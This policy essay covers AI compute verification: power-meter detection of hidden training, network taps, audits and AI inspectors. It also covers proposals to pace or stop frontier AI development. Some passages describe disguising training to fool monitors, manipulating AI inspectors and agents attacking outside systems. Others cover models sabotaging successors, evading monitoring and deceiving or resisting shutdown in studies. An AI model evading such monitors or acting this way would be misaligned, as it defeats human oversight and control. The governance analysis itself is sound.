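In a large training run, thousands of chips work in sync. When they pause together, a site's power draw can fall from nearly full to 20 to 25 percent within seconds and recover just as quickly, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Inference, or running a finished model to answer requests, draws power in a more random pattern. A meter on the power supply can detect this difference without reading any data, and the operator's software can't falsify the meter's readings.

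In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) clamped a probe onto the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program trained on these traces could tell training, inference and other work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Gargiulo then recorded another 680 traces of training disguised as inference.

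A detector that learns from examples of cheating may miss a disguise its makers did not think of. Against one of Gargiulo's disguises, detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent until an additional test restored it to at least 98 percent. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore used a program that learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of cheating.

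Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 chip and tested the program as a continuous monitor. The program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, though one false alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. Verifiers could wait for alarms on many chips at once, since a large training run would use many of them, but nobody has shown that this works.

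The monitor's weak point is its recordings of permitted work. If inspectors leave out a kind of permitted work, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly whenever that work runs, so they soon notice the omission. A corrupted recording is worse, because the monitor can then miss hidden training. Inspectors can run some known training as a check, but this exposes only some of these failures.

Kimpson's test used a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and did not include an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to beat the monitor. Testing whole data centres is even harder. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a detector for an entire site, but tests it on simulated electricity use for lack of real data.

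### Tapping the network

A record of the data entering and leaving a data centre would help verifiers check what the operator claims to have done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes network taps as one of six layers of verification. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would sit on a cluster's cables and record everything going in and out.

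The gateway would keep digital fingerprints of the data. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the code. If the operator later shows verifiers the file, they can check that it is the one that passed through the cable. Until then, verifiers can learn almost nothing about the file's content from the fingerprint.

The gateway is still a schematic design. It is meant to work without a processor that both sides trust, since rivals may never agree on one. But it can record traffic only on the cables it is connected to, and its designers leave the problem of undeclared computers to others.

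### Secure functions built into chips

A chip can also report which program it is running. Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which is already on sale, lets a chip send a report signed with a secret key stored in its hardware, so an outsider can check that the report came from a real chip. The customer's data stays encrypted.

The Institute for Progress thinks chipmakers could greatly improve these functions. A future chip might prove that it ran only approved models, or count its own operations. Unlike Kimpson's probe, which monitors a chip from outside, a secure chip could report exactly which program it ran.

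The product was built to protect customers, however, and would face much more pressure under an arms control agreement. The country under inspection would have the chips for years and could study them in its best laboratories. China would also have to trust a function that an American company designed. Even a good new design would take years to replace the chips already in use.

### Re-running a sample of the work

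Verifiers could check how AI chips are used without rerunning every job. The operator would keep a record of each job, and verifiers would rerun a random sample to check that the results match. The risk of an audit deters most people from cheating on their taxes, and random checks could deter operators in the same way.

If verifiers re-run a share *s* of the jobs, and *n* jobs in the record are forbidden, the probability of picking at least one of them is

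*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

With *s* at 1 percent and 300 forbidden jobs, the chance of re-running at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. Checking a cluster of 145,000 chips at this rate would take about 1,450 similar chips. The jobs could be re-run in the operator's own building, on machines that both sides have examined and that report only whether the results matched. Verifiers would have to allow for small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips.

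With only 30 forbidden jobs, the probability that a random 1 percent sample includes at least one of them falls to 26 percent. If a whole training run counted as one job, the probability would be 1 percent, so verifiers would need to divide long runs into short pieces. A 100-day run consists of 2,400 one-hour pieces, and a 1 percent sample would almost certainly include some of them.

This assumes that the forbidden jobs are in the record. If the operator leaves out 290 of the 300, the probability of picking one of the other ten is under 10 percent. If the operator leaves out all 300, the probability is zero, even if half of the record is re-run.

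The hard part is verifying that a record of chip use is complete, because verifiers don't know what might be missing. They would need to show that the declared jobs account for everything the chips did, in every hour, and that no other chips exist. That requires a chip count and a record of network traffic. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing, but that the limit becomes much tighter when verifiers can also re-run the declared work.

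### AI inspectors

Verifiers can't answer some questions by reading a meter. For example, an agreement might ban research on making viruses more dangerous but allow other biology research. To tell the two apart, a verifier would have to read a company's files, and no company wants a rival government to do that.

An AI inspector could examine a company's files inside a sealed computer. Both sides would first agree on a model and a question, such as whether the company had trained on forbidden data. The model would answer yes or no and then have its memory erased. Each answer would reveal at most one bit of information, but ten thousand answers could reveal much more, so an agreement would have to limit the number of questions.

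The main danger with AI inspectors is that the inspected side could manipulate them, and no developer has yet built a model that reliably resists this. Each government might also suspect the other of hiding a flaw in the model. The Institute for Progress expects attackers and defenders to constantly adapt to each other, and would use AI inspectors only alongside other methods.

### Sending people instead

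*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that governments could skip most of this technology. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could question employees, enter data centres and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, but not change anything. AI companies already record most of this for their own use. The inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute.

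Inspectors with this much access would probably notice a large forbidden run. They could also enforce rules that can't be checked with a power meter, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research without human supervision.

Whole-lab inspections would leave almost nothing private. Choussat and Khoja reply that a state could easily steal the companies' secrets anyway. But theft is slower and less complete than daily access to everything, and a government may not want to make its rival's job easier. Choussat and Khoja also compare their plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted warheads at each other's bases. Those inspectors counted objects under covers and could not see how the bombs worked, whereas whole-lab inspectors would see the code.

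Human inspectors would still need a count of the chips, because they can't visit a laboratory they don't know about. Choussat and Khoja would get this count from manufacturers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use. Their plan is most useful as a stopgap for governments that decide to act before verification technology is ready and accept that they will lose some secrets.

### Intelligence and satellites

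Intelligence agencies can track foreign compute without the other side's permission. A site that uses 152 megawatts needs large power lines and gives off heat that infrared sensors can detect. Spies, intercepted messages and shipping records can help identify who owns the chips inside. The Institute for Progress wants American agencies to track foreign compute as they already track nuclear material, and expects them to do much of the verification if governments reach a deal soon.

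Satellite images can show that a data centre exists and roughly how big it is, but they show very little about what it computes. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the site in the example would need only 15 megawatts after one year and 1.5 after two, making it much easier to mistake for an ordinary business. Agencies may also refuse to reveal how they learned about a site, so a government could be certain that its rival was cheating but unable to convince anyone else.

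### Chips that can't train

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed that factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make *inference-only chips*, which can run a finished model but aren't practical for training a new one. Verifiers could then check the design at the factory and worry less about how each chip is used afterwards.

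This is possible because training requires operations that inference doesn't. To answer a question, a chip passes it through the model's weights, which stay fixed. To train a model, the chip must also calculate how each weight should change and then update it. A chipmaker can restrict those extra operations, or build an approved model's weights permanently into the circuits.

Companies already sell chips designed mainly for inference, which shows that inference-only production could be economical. Their makers designed these chips to be fast and cheap, and did not try to prevent training. Some other chips have a model built into the circuits. Few customers want them because a better model usually comes out within months, but Fithian and his colleagues expect demand to grow if an agreement stops new frontier models.

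The older chips are the main problem, because they would stay in use while factories prepared to make inference-only chips. Verifiers would need a nearly complete count of the older chips, and meters or inspectors to monitor them until governments retired them. Fithian acknowledges that the tools for this are still in development. Inference-only chips also wouldn't stop companies from getting better results from an existing model by having it compute for longer.

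### Who does this work now

The Institute for Progress says that, by optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. That is about half the number of technical staff at Britain's AISI. The people working on verification have to cover everything from chip design to cryptography.

Much of the recent experimental work comes from universities and research fellowships. Kimpson, who works at the University of Melbourne and with MATS, an AI safety fellowship programme, used a chip hosted by the engineering company Amodo Design. Gargiulo did his study at Pivotal Research, which also runs fellowships. Such programmes can fund an experiment on one chip, but not a year of tests on thousands of chips.

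Companies have little reason to build verification tools, since they can't sell a device that proves compliance with an agreement that doesn't exist. If public money should go to projects that industry wouldn't pay for anyway, verification qualifies more clearly than most safety research. Companies may still find the tools useful for showing one another that they have all taken a costly security measure, or have all left dangerous virology data out of their training.

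### The Institute for Progress plan

The Institute for Progress wants the American testing centre and industry to lead an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC). Charities could run it without the government, but officials know which claims a treaty would need to check, and companies may not cooperate with each other unless the government asks. The consortium would set targets and deadlines, give grants to technical teams and advise diplomats on what they could realistically verify.

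A drawback of American leadership is that other countries may distrust devices the US government helped to design. Ideally, they would take part or at least observe, but the institute would rather start quickly than wait for them. Starting without them is reasonable for early prototypes, which both sides can later take apart, but it would be a mistake for a finished device, because China has no reason to install equipment it can't examine.

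Researchers need testbeds of chips they can tamper with and break. One advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack can cost more than $3 million. A good test cluster might cost tens of millions, which is more than the American centre's budget for 2026, so the consortium would ask AI and cloud companies to lend or donate hardware.

Small prizes would go to anyone who solved a well-defined problem, such as detecting from meter readings that chips are training a model, even when someone tries to disguise it. Another prize could reward speeding up zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that can show a particular model produced an answer without revealing anything else. These proofs are far too slow for frontier models, but an earlier series of contests, the ZPrize, paid out more than $4 million and made this kind of cryptography 2.3 to 11.3 times faster on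 average, and up to 150 times faster in one category.

The larger contest would imitate a treaty. Each team, perhaps from a national AI institute or a company, would get a cluster of less than one megawatt, enough for at most about 950 H100s. The teams would agree on mock rules, such as "inference only", and install verification tools in one another's clusters. They would then win money for breaking the rules unnoticed or for proving that another team had broken them. But even the best contest won't attract as much effort as a major intelligence agency would put into cheating on a real treaty.

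**A verifiable data centre.** A meter and a network tap that each work alone may fail when used together, or slow the computers down so much that nobody would use them. The consortium would build a pilot data centre with all the tools installed, and intelligence agencies would try to get around them. The plan does not include a cost estimate. RAND, a research institute, has estimated that a small data centre secure enough to protect a model's weights from foreign states would cost $37 to $50 million. That data centre would have to be separate from the pilot, because verification equipment can give spies extra ways in.

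DARPA would pay for complete working prototypes, and the National Science Foundation would pay for the underlying science. The foundation has set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, a programme that supports work too big for one university laboratory. Verification projects would compete with every other field for that money, but funding them wouldn't need a new vote in Congress.

A government with little money could start with the testbeds and the small prizes, which will be useful whatever a treaty eventually requires. It could leave the data centre until the contests have shown which tools survive an attack. The weakest part of the plan is its dependence on the American centre, which has no permanent director and little money to spare.

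### How far the Project Vela comparison goes

The Institute for Progress compares its DARPA programme with Project Vela, through which the agency learned to detect nuclear explosions. DARPA, then called ARPA, started Vela in 1959, four years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It paid for seismometers, ground stations and satellites designed to detect radiation from nuclear tests. The first pair of satellites went up in October 1963, the month the treaty took effect.

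The timing supports the case for paying early, and so does the content of the treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, largely because governments couldn't agree on the inspections needed to tell a small test from an earthquake. With an AI agreement, poor verification might instead lead governments to restrict too much. If verifiers can tell only whether a data centre is running, governments may have to choose between shutting it down and leaving it alone.

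The comparison fails in other ways. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so the United States could watch for Soviet tests from outside the Soviet Union. An AI training run produces no such signal, and most of the methods above require equipment or people inside the rival's buildings. AI verification needs good instruments, as Vela did, but both sides must also accept them.

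A bomb test is also easy to distinguish from other events, whereas AI training runs on the same chips as inference, often in the same building. The smallest training run worth hiding also shrinks tenfold every year, which was not true of nuclear explosions. A seismometer from 1963 would still detect a large test today, but a method that can find 145,000 chips may be useless for finding 1,450.

Even Vela produced a signal that experts still disagree about. In 1979 one of its satellites recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa, which is typical of a nuclear explosion, but it remains disputed whether there was one. AI verifiers should expect doubtful signals far more often, since lawful computing can produce them every day.

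## Designing powers to slow or stop development, and deciding when to create them

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and the total soon passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Pacing* means controlling how fast companies develop the most capable AI, which may involve slowing some activities without stopping all of them. The technical tools would include verification equipment. A government would also need rules for when to slow development and an official with the power to enforce them.

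The letter is about AI systems that do the research needed to build the next AI systems. The Institute for Progress finds three claims in it: companies are close to fully automating this research, doing so would pose serious risks, and building the option to pace AI development is a good response. It thinks only the first claim is supported by much data. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. But as of August 2026, independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in AI progress overall.

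The letter doesn't describe a mechanism for pacing, so other groups have proposed their own.

### A threshold that moves resources

The Institute for Progress proposes slowing research only if a danger appears. Officials would first identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving more customers, building applications like drug discovery tools, or doing research that makes further automation safer.

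This plan costs little if the danger never appears, and even an industry that limited its pace might improve its models much faster than companies do today. But the thresholds don't have numbers yet, and the institute leaves open whether the government should influence where the resources go. The incentives may also be too weak, because a company that expects to win an enormous market by automating its research first could turn down a generous subsidy.

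### Limits on how companies use their chips

The AI Futures Project proposes more definite rules, which it drew up in about a week. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts with a pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The pause would last until officials had rules under which training could resume. A government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their computing power to answer outside customers' requests.

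One such set of rules would require a company to use at least 70 percent of its computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. Auditors inside the company would check these percentages. The company would also have to publish almost all the code and results from the 25 percent, so it would have little reason to use that computing power for secret product development that rivals could read about. The auditors therefore wouldn't have to judge whether a project was really about safety.

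A company with 500,000 chips would have 25,000 left for everything else. A training run that takes 100 days on 145,000 chips would take 580 days on 25,000. Better training methods would shorten that, so officials would measure models' capabilities regularly and adjust the shares. One possible loophole is selling models to another AI company's researchers, which would count as serving customers but still speed up AI research.

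Lifland and colleagues also consider a rule that would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finishes training. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a nine-month-old model can complete tasks only about a fifth as long as the newest model can. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage its successor's training.

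Lifland and colleagues' preferred long-term rule is a legal limit on the risk each company creates, as estimated by independent assessors. Their example is a limit of a 1 percent chance per month of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The rule would reward companies for choosing safer methods, even less efficient ones. But a company that used its full allowance every month would run a risk of about 11 percent in a year, and nobody can reliably measure a risk of 1 percent. They acknowledge that such subjective assessments give a malicious or incompetent government more room to misuse the rule.

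No federal law clearly lets a US official order a company to stop training an AI model. Some people believe the government could require companies to pace AI development today with almost no preparation, and they may be right about the practical steps.

### A treaty with training limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, wants to prevent the creation of *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

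The ban would cover training runs far smaller than those used for today's most advanced models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train its R1 model, and the ban would make it illegal to repeat that training. People could keep using existing models.

The treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations if each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, because they would weaken these limits.

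Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Lifland and colleagues reply that American limits would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. Copying may explain part of China's progress, but Chinese companies also do their own research, so an American pause would probably slow them but not stop them.

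The treaty could last for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that it would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, risk exposing secrets, and create some openings for authoritarian control. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 could reasonably reject the treaty.

The table compares these designs with the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress.

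| | If-then plan | Computing shares | MIRI treaty | FRONTIER Act order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Dangerous automated research, threshold not yet set | None; the limits apply from the start | Training above 10^24 operations | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Who decides | Not settled | Government, with outside auditors | Council led by the US and China | US commerce secretary |
| Scope | The riskiest automated research | Each frontier company's computing power | Training, chips and some research worldwide | One developer's model or activity |
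| Appeal | Not settled | Not settled | Council members can renegotiate the limits | Fast hearing, then federal courts |
| End | Not settled | Officials adjust the shares over time | When superintelligence can be built safely | When the risk has passed |

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict AI development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill's thresholds for catastrophic risk, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, match those in California's law.

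The bill has the most detailed safeguards of the four designs. A developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026) adds that these orders would be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. That would discourage improvised orders like the one that took Claude Mythos offline, although officials could still cite a different reason.

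The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the fine would be substantial but might not make it comply.

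Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But the bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill probably wouldn't have covered it.

Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require companies to install a kill switch but let them decide when to use it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that lawmakers haven't made clear who would pull such switches, what they would shut off or when their use would be justified. For example, a shutdown aimed at criminals would also stop bookings at a hospital that uses the same model to schedule appointments.

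Two newer proposals go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act is a bipartisan discussion draft. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as the FRONTIER Act would.

Other bills would give officials more information. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, would make large developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours for the most severe, according to National Law Review's *Tug of War* (2026). The draft would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a company is ignoring a warning about an internal model, and they are more likely to speak up if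 the company can't legally fire them for it.

### What the new Congress could pass

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, in which senators extend debate to block a vote, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, or at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

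A veto is a real possibility. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He has since said he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" (MeriTalk, *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*).

The day after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the new Congress would pass a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act within a few months of taking office. Hashim thought the defeat might also persuade Trump to sign it. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* is less optimistic, because Democrats disagree about licensing and liability, and attention will soon turn to the 2028 presidential race.

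The podcast host Rob Wiblin expects strong rules to get 60 votes in the Senate but not the 67 needed to override a veto. He sees signs that whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches could attract enough Republicans to reach 67. If he is right, Congress is more likely to improve officials' information than to create a strong licensing system. It could also attach AI measures to the annual defence bill or a spending bill, which are much harder for a president to veto.

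### The case for waiting for evidence

Two Republican senators disagreed on 16 September 2026 about when to pass AI laws. Kennedy tried to fast-track his kill switch bill, and Rand Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology first. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software for prescribing drugs, and offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

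They were arguing about the *evidence dilemma*, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. Paul's side has several good arguments. Rules written early can build mistakes into law, such as thresholds based only on training compute. A bill written in a hurry can fail to cover the incident that prompted it, as the Kill Switch Act does by exempting testing.

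Powers to stop development also concentrate authority in officials who may misuse it. Large companies can afford the lawyers and auditors that complicated rules require, but a start-up may not be able to.

Delay also harms people. If AI would have found a cancer drug that saves 100,000 lives a year, about 50,000 people die because of a six-month delay. Those patients will never know which drug they missed, so politicians will rarely hear from them. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* predicts that a national ban on data centres would harm innovation.

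### The case for creating powers first

Companies keep developing AI while Congress studies it, so the people who would lose from regulation may call for more research precisely because research takes time. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a committee to fund research on smoking and health. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product", and for decades the industry insisted that scientists had not settled the question.

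Most people who ask for more evidence about AI aren't doing this. A reasonable test is whether they will say which result would change their minds, who should produce it and by when. Paul's committee would be more convincing with a six-month deadline and a list of findings that would justify a law.

A government can also create a power before it knows whether it will need to use it, just as a fire brigade buys a fire engine before it knows which house will burn. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about military planners, who prepare for an attack without first agreeing how likely it is.

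Drafting a law before a crisis may also produce a better one. Wiblin expects that after a severe AI accident, more legislators who know little about AI will join the debate, and angry voters may want to punish the companies. The Institute for Progress shares this worry and sees the proposed data centre ban as an example. If a careful bill already existed, Congress would not have to improvise.

Paul Christiano, the former head of safety at the American testing centre, thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and institutions to stop later. He believes that developing AI in the fastest and easiest way would lead to something like a 50 percent chance of AI systems taking over. But he stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion, because there is no model or comparable past event to calculate it from. His estimate is a reason to investigate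 and prepare, but not a basis for choosing between a three-month pause and a three-year one.

### How strong the evidence for loss of control is

Christiano fears *loss of control*, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. Three reviewers rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property and had findings that would apply outside the laboratory.

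They concluded that loss of control is only "weakly plausible". The evidence for strategic deception was the broadest, with seven assessments, but much of it came from artificial situations. Two studies of whether models can copy themselves to other computers had conflicting results. The evidence was slightly against models having situational awareness, an understanding of themselves and their circumstances. No study scored highly on whether its results would apply in the real world.

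"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, and Uuk and colleagues warn against reading it as a probability. Similarly, a doctor can't conclude from a blurred X-ray that a patient probably has no fracture. The review also covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the agents that attacked real targets in the summer of 2026.

But supporters of stop powers shouldn't dismiss the review. Studies with striking results attract more attention, so the 19 studies it reviewed probably overstate the danger, if anything, and even they don't provide strong evidence of it. Officials would be wrong to say that science has shown AI will escape human control.

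Better evidence may never arrive, because to show that a model would take over a company's computers, researchers might have to let it try, which no responsible laboratory would do. A government that waited for that kind of proof might get it only from a disaster. Uuk and colleagues recommend steady investment in testing rather than dismissal or alarm.

### Whether the option could disappear

In August 2026, Peter Barnett of MIRI argued that if governments wait, they could lose the ability to restrain AI. *The Closing Window* describes 15 ways this could happen. Barnett considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible.

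One difficulty is the spread of chips. Most computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but companies sell more chips to more places every year. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips secretly before it starts, so a badly timed announcement could make the problem worse.

Progress in algorithms is harder to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a better method. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 5 × 10^26 operations to train today. Someone could train an equally capable model under MIRI's limit of 10^24 after 5.7 years at the slower rate, or after 18 months at the faster one.

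Dangerous models are also much easier to run than to train. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A developer that deleted an unreleased model might still be unable to prove to another government that no copy survived.

The four reversible problems include governments that refuse inspections and companies with too much political influence. A new government could allow inspections, but it couldn't recall a model that had already been downloaded. If Barnett is right, officials should prioritise chip records and model security, and can take longer over institutions that a later law could fix. He adds that the point of no return may pass without anyone recognising it, which makes planning to act at the last moment risky.

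### Whether keeping the option is cheap

Barnett claims that governments can preserve the option to slow or stop development at relatively small cost today. This is plausible for measures such as recording chip sales, funding verification research and drafting emergency laws, but their value depends on how much they improve the chance of success.

Suppose these preparations cost $500 million a year for ten years, or $5 billion in total. A government estimates a 5 percent chance that it will need to restrain AI in that time, and success would prevent $1 trillion of harm. If the preparations raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points, their expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.2 × $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so they are worth the cost. If they raise it by only 5 points, the expected benefit is $2.5 billion, which is less than they cost.

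Preserving the whole option would require much more drastic action. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could greatly help to develop a harmful successor, and warns that rules may fail if they let anyone build even one such model. Automated AI research could produce models like that, and OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate their AI research by 2028. Governments might therefore have to stop both companies from reaching one of their main goals.

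Low-cost preparations, such as a chip register or an emergency law, would delay the loss of the option to slow or stop AI development but not prevent it, because algorithms would keep improving and spies could still copy model weights. The preparations could still be worth the money, but a government that makes them shouldn't assume it can wait as long as it likes.

### The lead-time problem

Governments also need time to create a power. Obernolte and Trahan released their AI draft in June 2026 and then split it into 11 bills, because as many as eight House committees could claim jurisdiction over it. By mid-September, none had reached the House floor. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, quotes Obernolte calling it "a frustratingly slow process". Obernolte's separate whistleblower bill went to committee in May 2025 and hadn't received a vote there 18 months later.

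If a power takes *L* months to create and the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months, that length grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

in the meantime. With *L* at 18 and *d* at 4, the factor is 2^4.5, or about 23. A model that could complete 16-hour tasks at the start would have successors that complete tasks of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. The Institute for Progress cites a slower doubling time of about seven months, which gives a factor of only six.

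| Time to create the power | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 9 months | 4.8-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 18 months | 23-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 36 months | 512-fold | 35-fold |

How dangerous a model is depends not only on the length of the tasks it can do, but also on which tasks they are, how reliably it does them, whether it tends to misbehave and how well its safeguards work. A 23-fold increase in task length therefore does not make a model 23 times as dangerous. Most of these measurements come from software and hacking tasks, so they provide little evidence about skills such as laboratory biology. The trend could also slow, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws.

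Danger can also rise much faster than task length. If breaking into a bank takes 30 hours of skilled work, a model that can complete only 16-hour tasks may be almost harmless to the bank. If task length doubles every four months, the model's successors would reach 30 hours in less than four months.

What the calculation does show is that lawmakers will be writing rules for models they haven't seen. It also shows how early they have to start. If officials want a power ready when models can complete tasks of length *H*, they should begin when the length reaches

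*H* / 2^(*L*/*d*)

Suppose governments want a power in place by the time AI models can complete two-week projects, or 80 hours of work. If creating the power takes 18 months and the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, governments should start when models can complete 3.5-hour tasks. If they wait until models can complete 16-hour tasks, models will reach 80 hours in about nine months, and the power will arrive about nine months late.

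A government can shorten the lead time by doing the slow parts in advance. Congress could create the office, fund its staff and settle the appeals process now, but let the stop power take effect only if a stated condition is met. The lead time would then depend on how fast the office could act, and might be days.

### Triggers set in advance

A *trigger* is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that allows or requires officials to take a named action once it is met. The Institute for Progress hopes that concrete thresholds will help people who disagree about the likelihood of dangerous AI to compromise. Those who consider it very unlikely can accept a strict rule that applies only if the danger appears, because they expect it never to be used, while those who think danger is near get a law before the emergency.

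Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for reviewing plans: AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or evidence that AI has largely automated more than half of AI research. These are sensible conditions for a review, which costs little if the alarm is false. A decision to stop a company's work should need stronger evidence. An invented set of rules shows how the steps might fit together:

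- If a model completes half of a set of two-week software projects, its developer must give government testers access within seven days.
- If agents do more than half of a company's AI research, the company needs an outside review before its next large training run.
- If testers show that a model can get around its developer's monitoring and attack outside systems, internal use stops for 60 days, and only a court can extend the halt.

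Early steps also address a criticism of the FRONTIER Act. The non-profit Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. An official whose only power is to shut down a company will hesitate to use it, even when a smaller measure would have solved the problem months earlier.

### How triggers fail

If a law is vague about when an emergency power applies, people will have to argue about it during the emergency. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill from Congresswoman Lori Trahan, defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". That definition doesn't settle whether a model that could attack a power grid, but has shown no sign of doing so, is an impending risk. A worried official would say it is, and the company's lawyers would disagree.

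A ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September has a similar problem. It would cover systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance. Models already beat most people at mathematics but can fail at tasks a child finds easy, so whether the ban covers a system would depend on which tasks the regulator counts.

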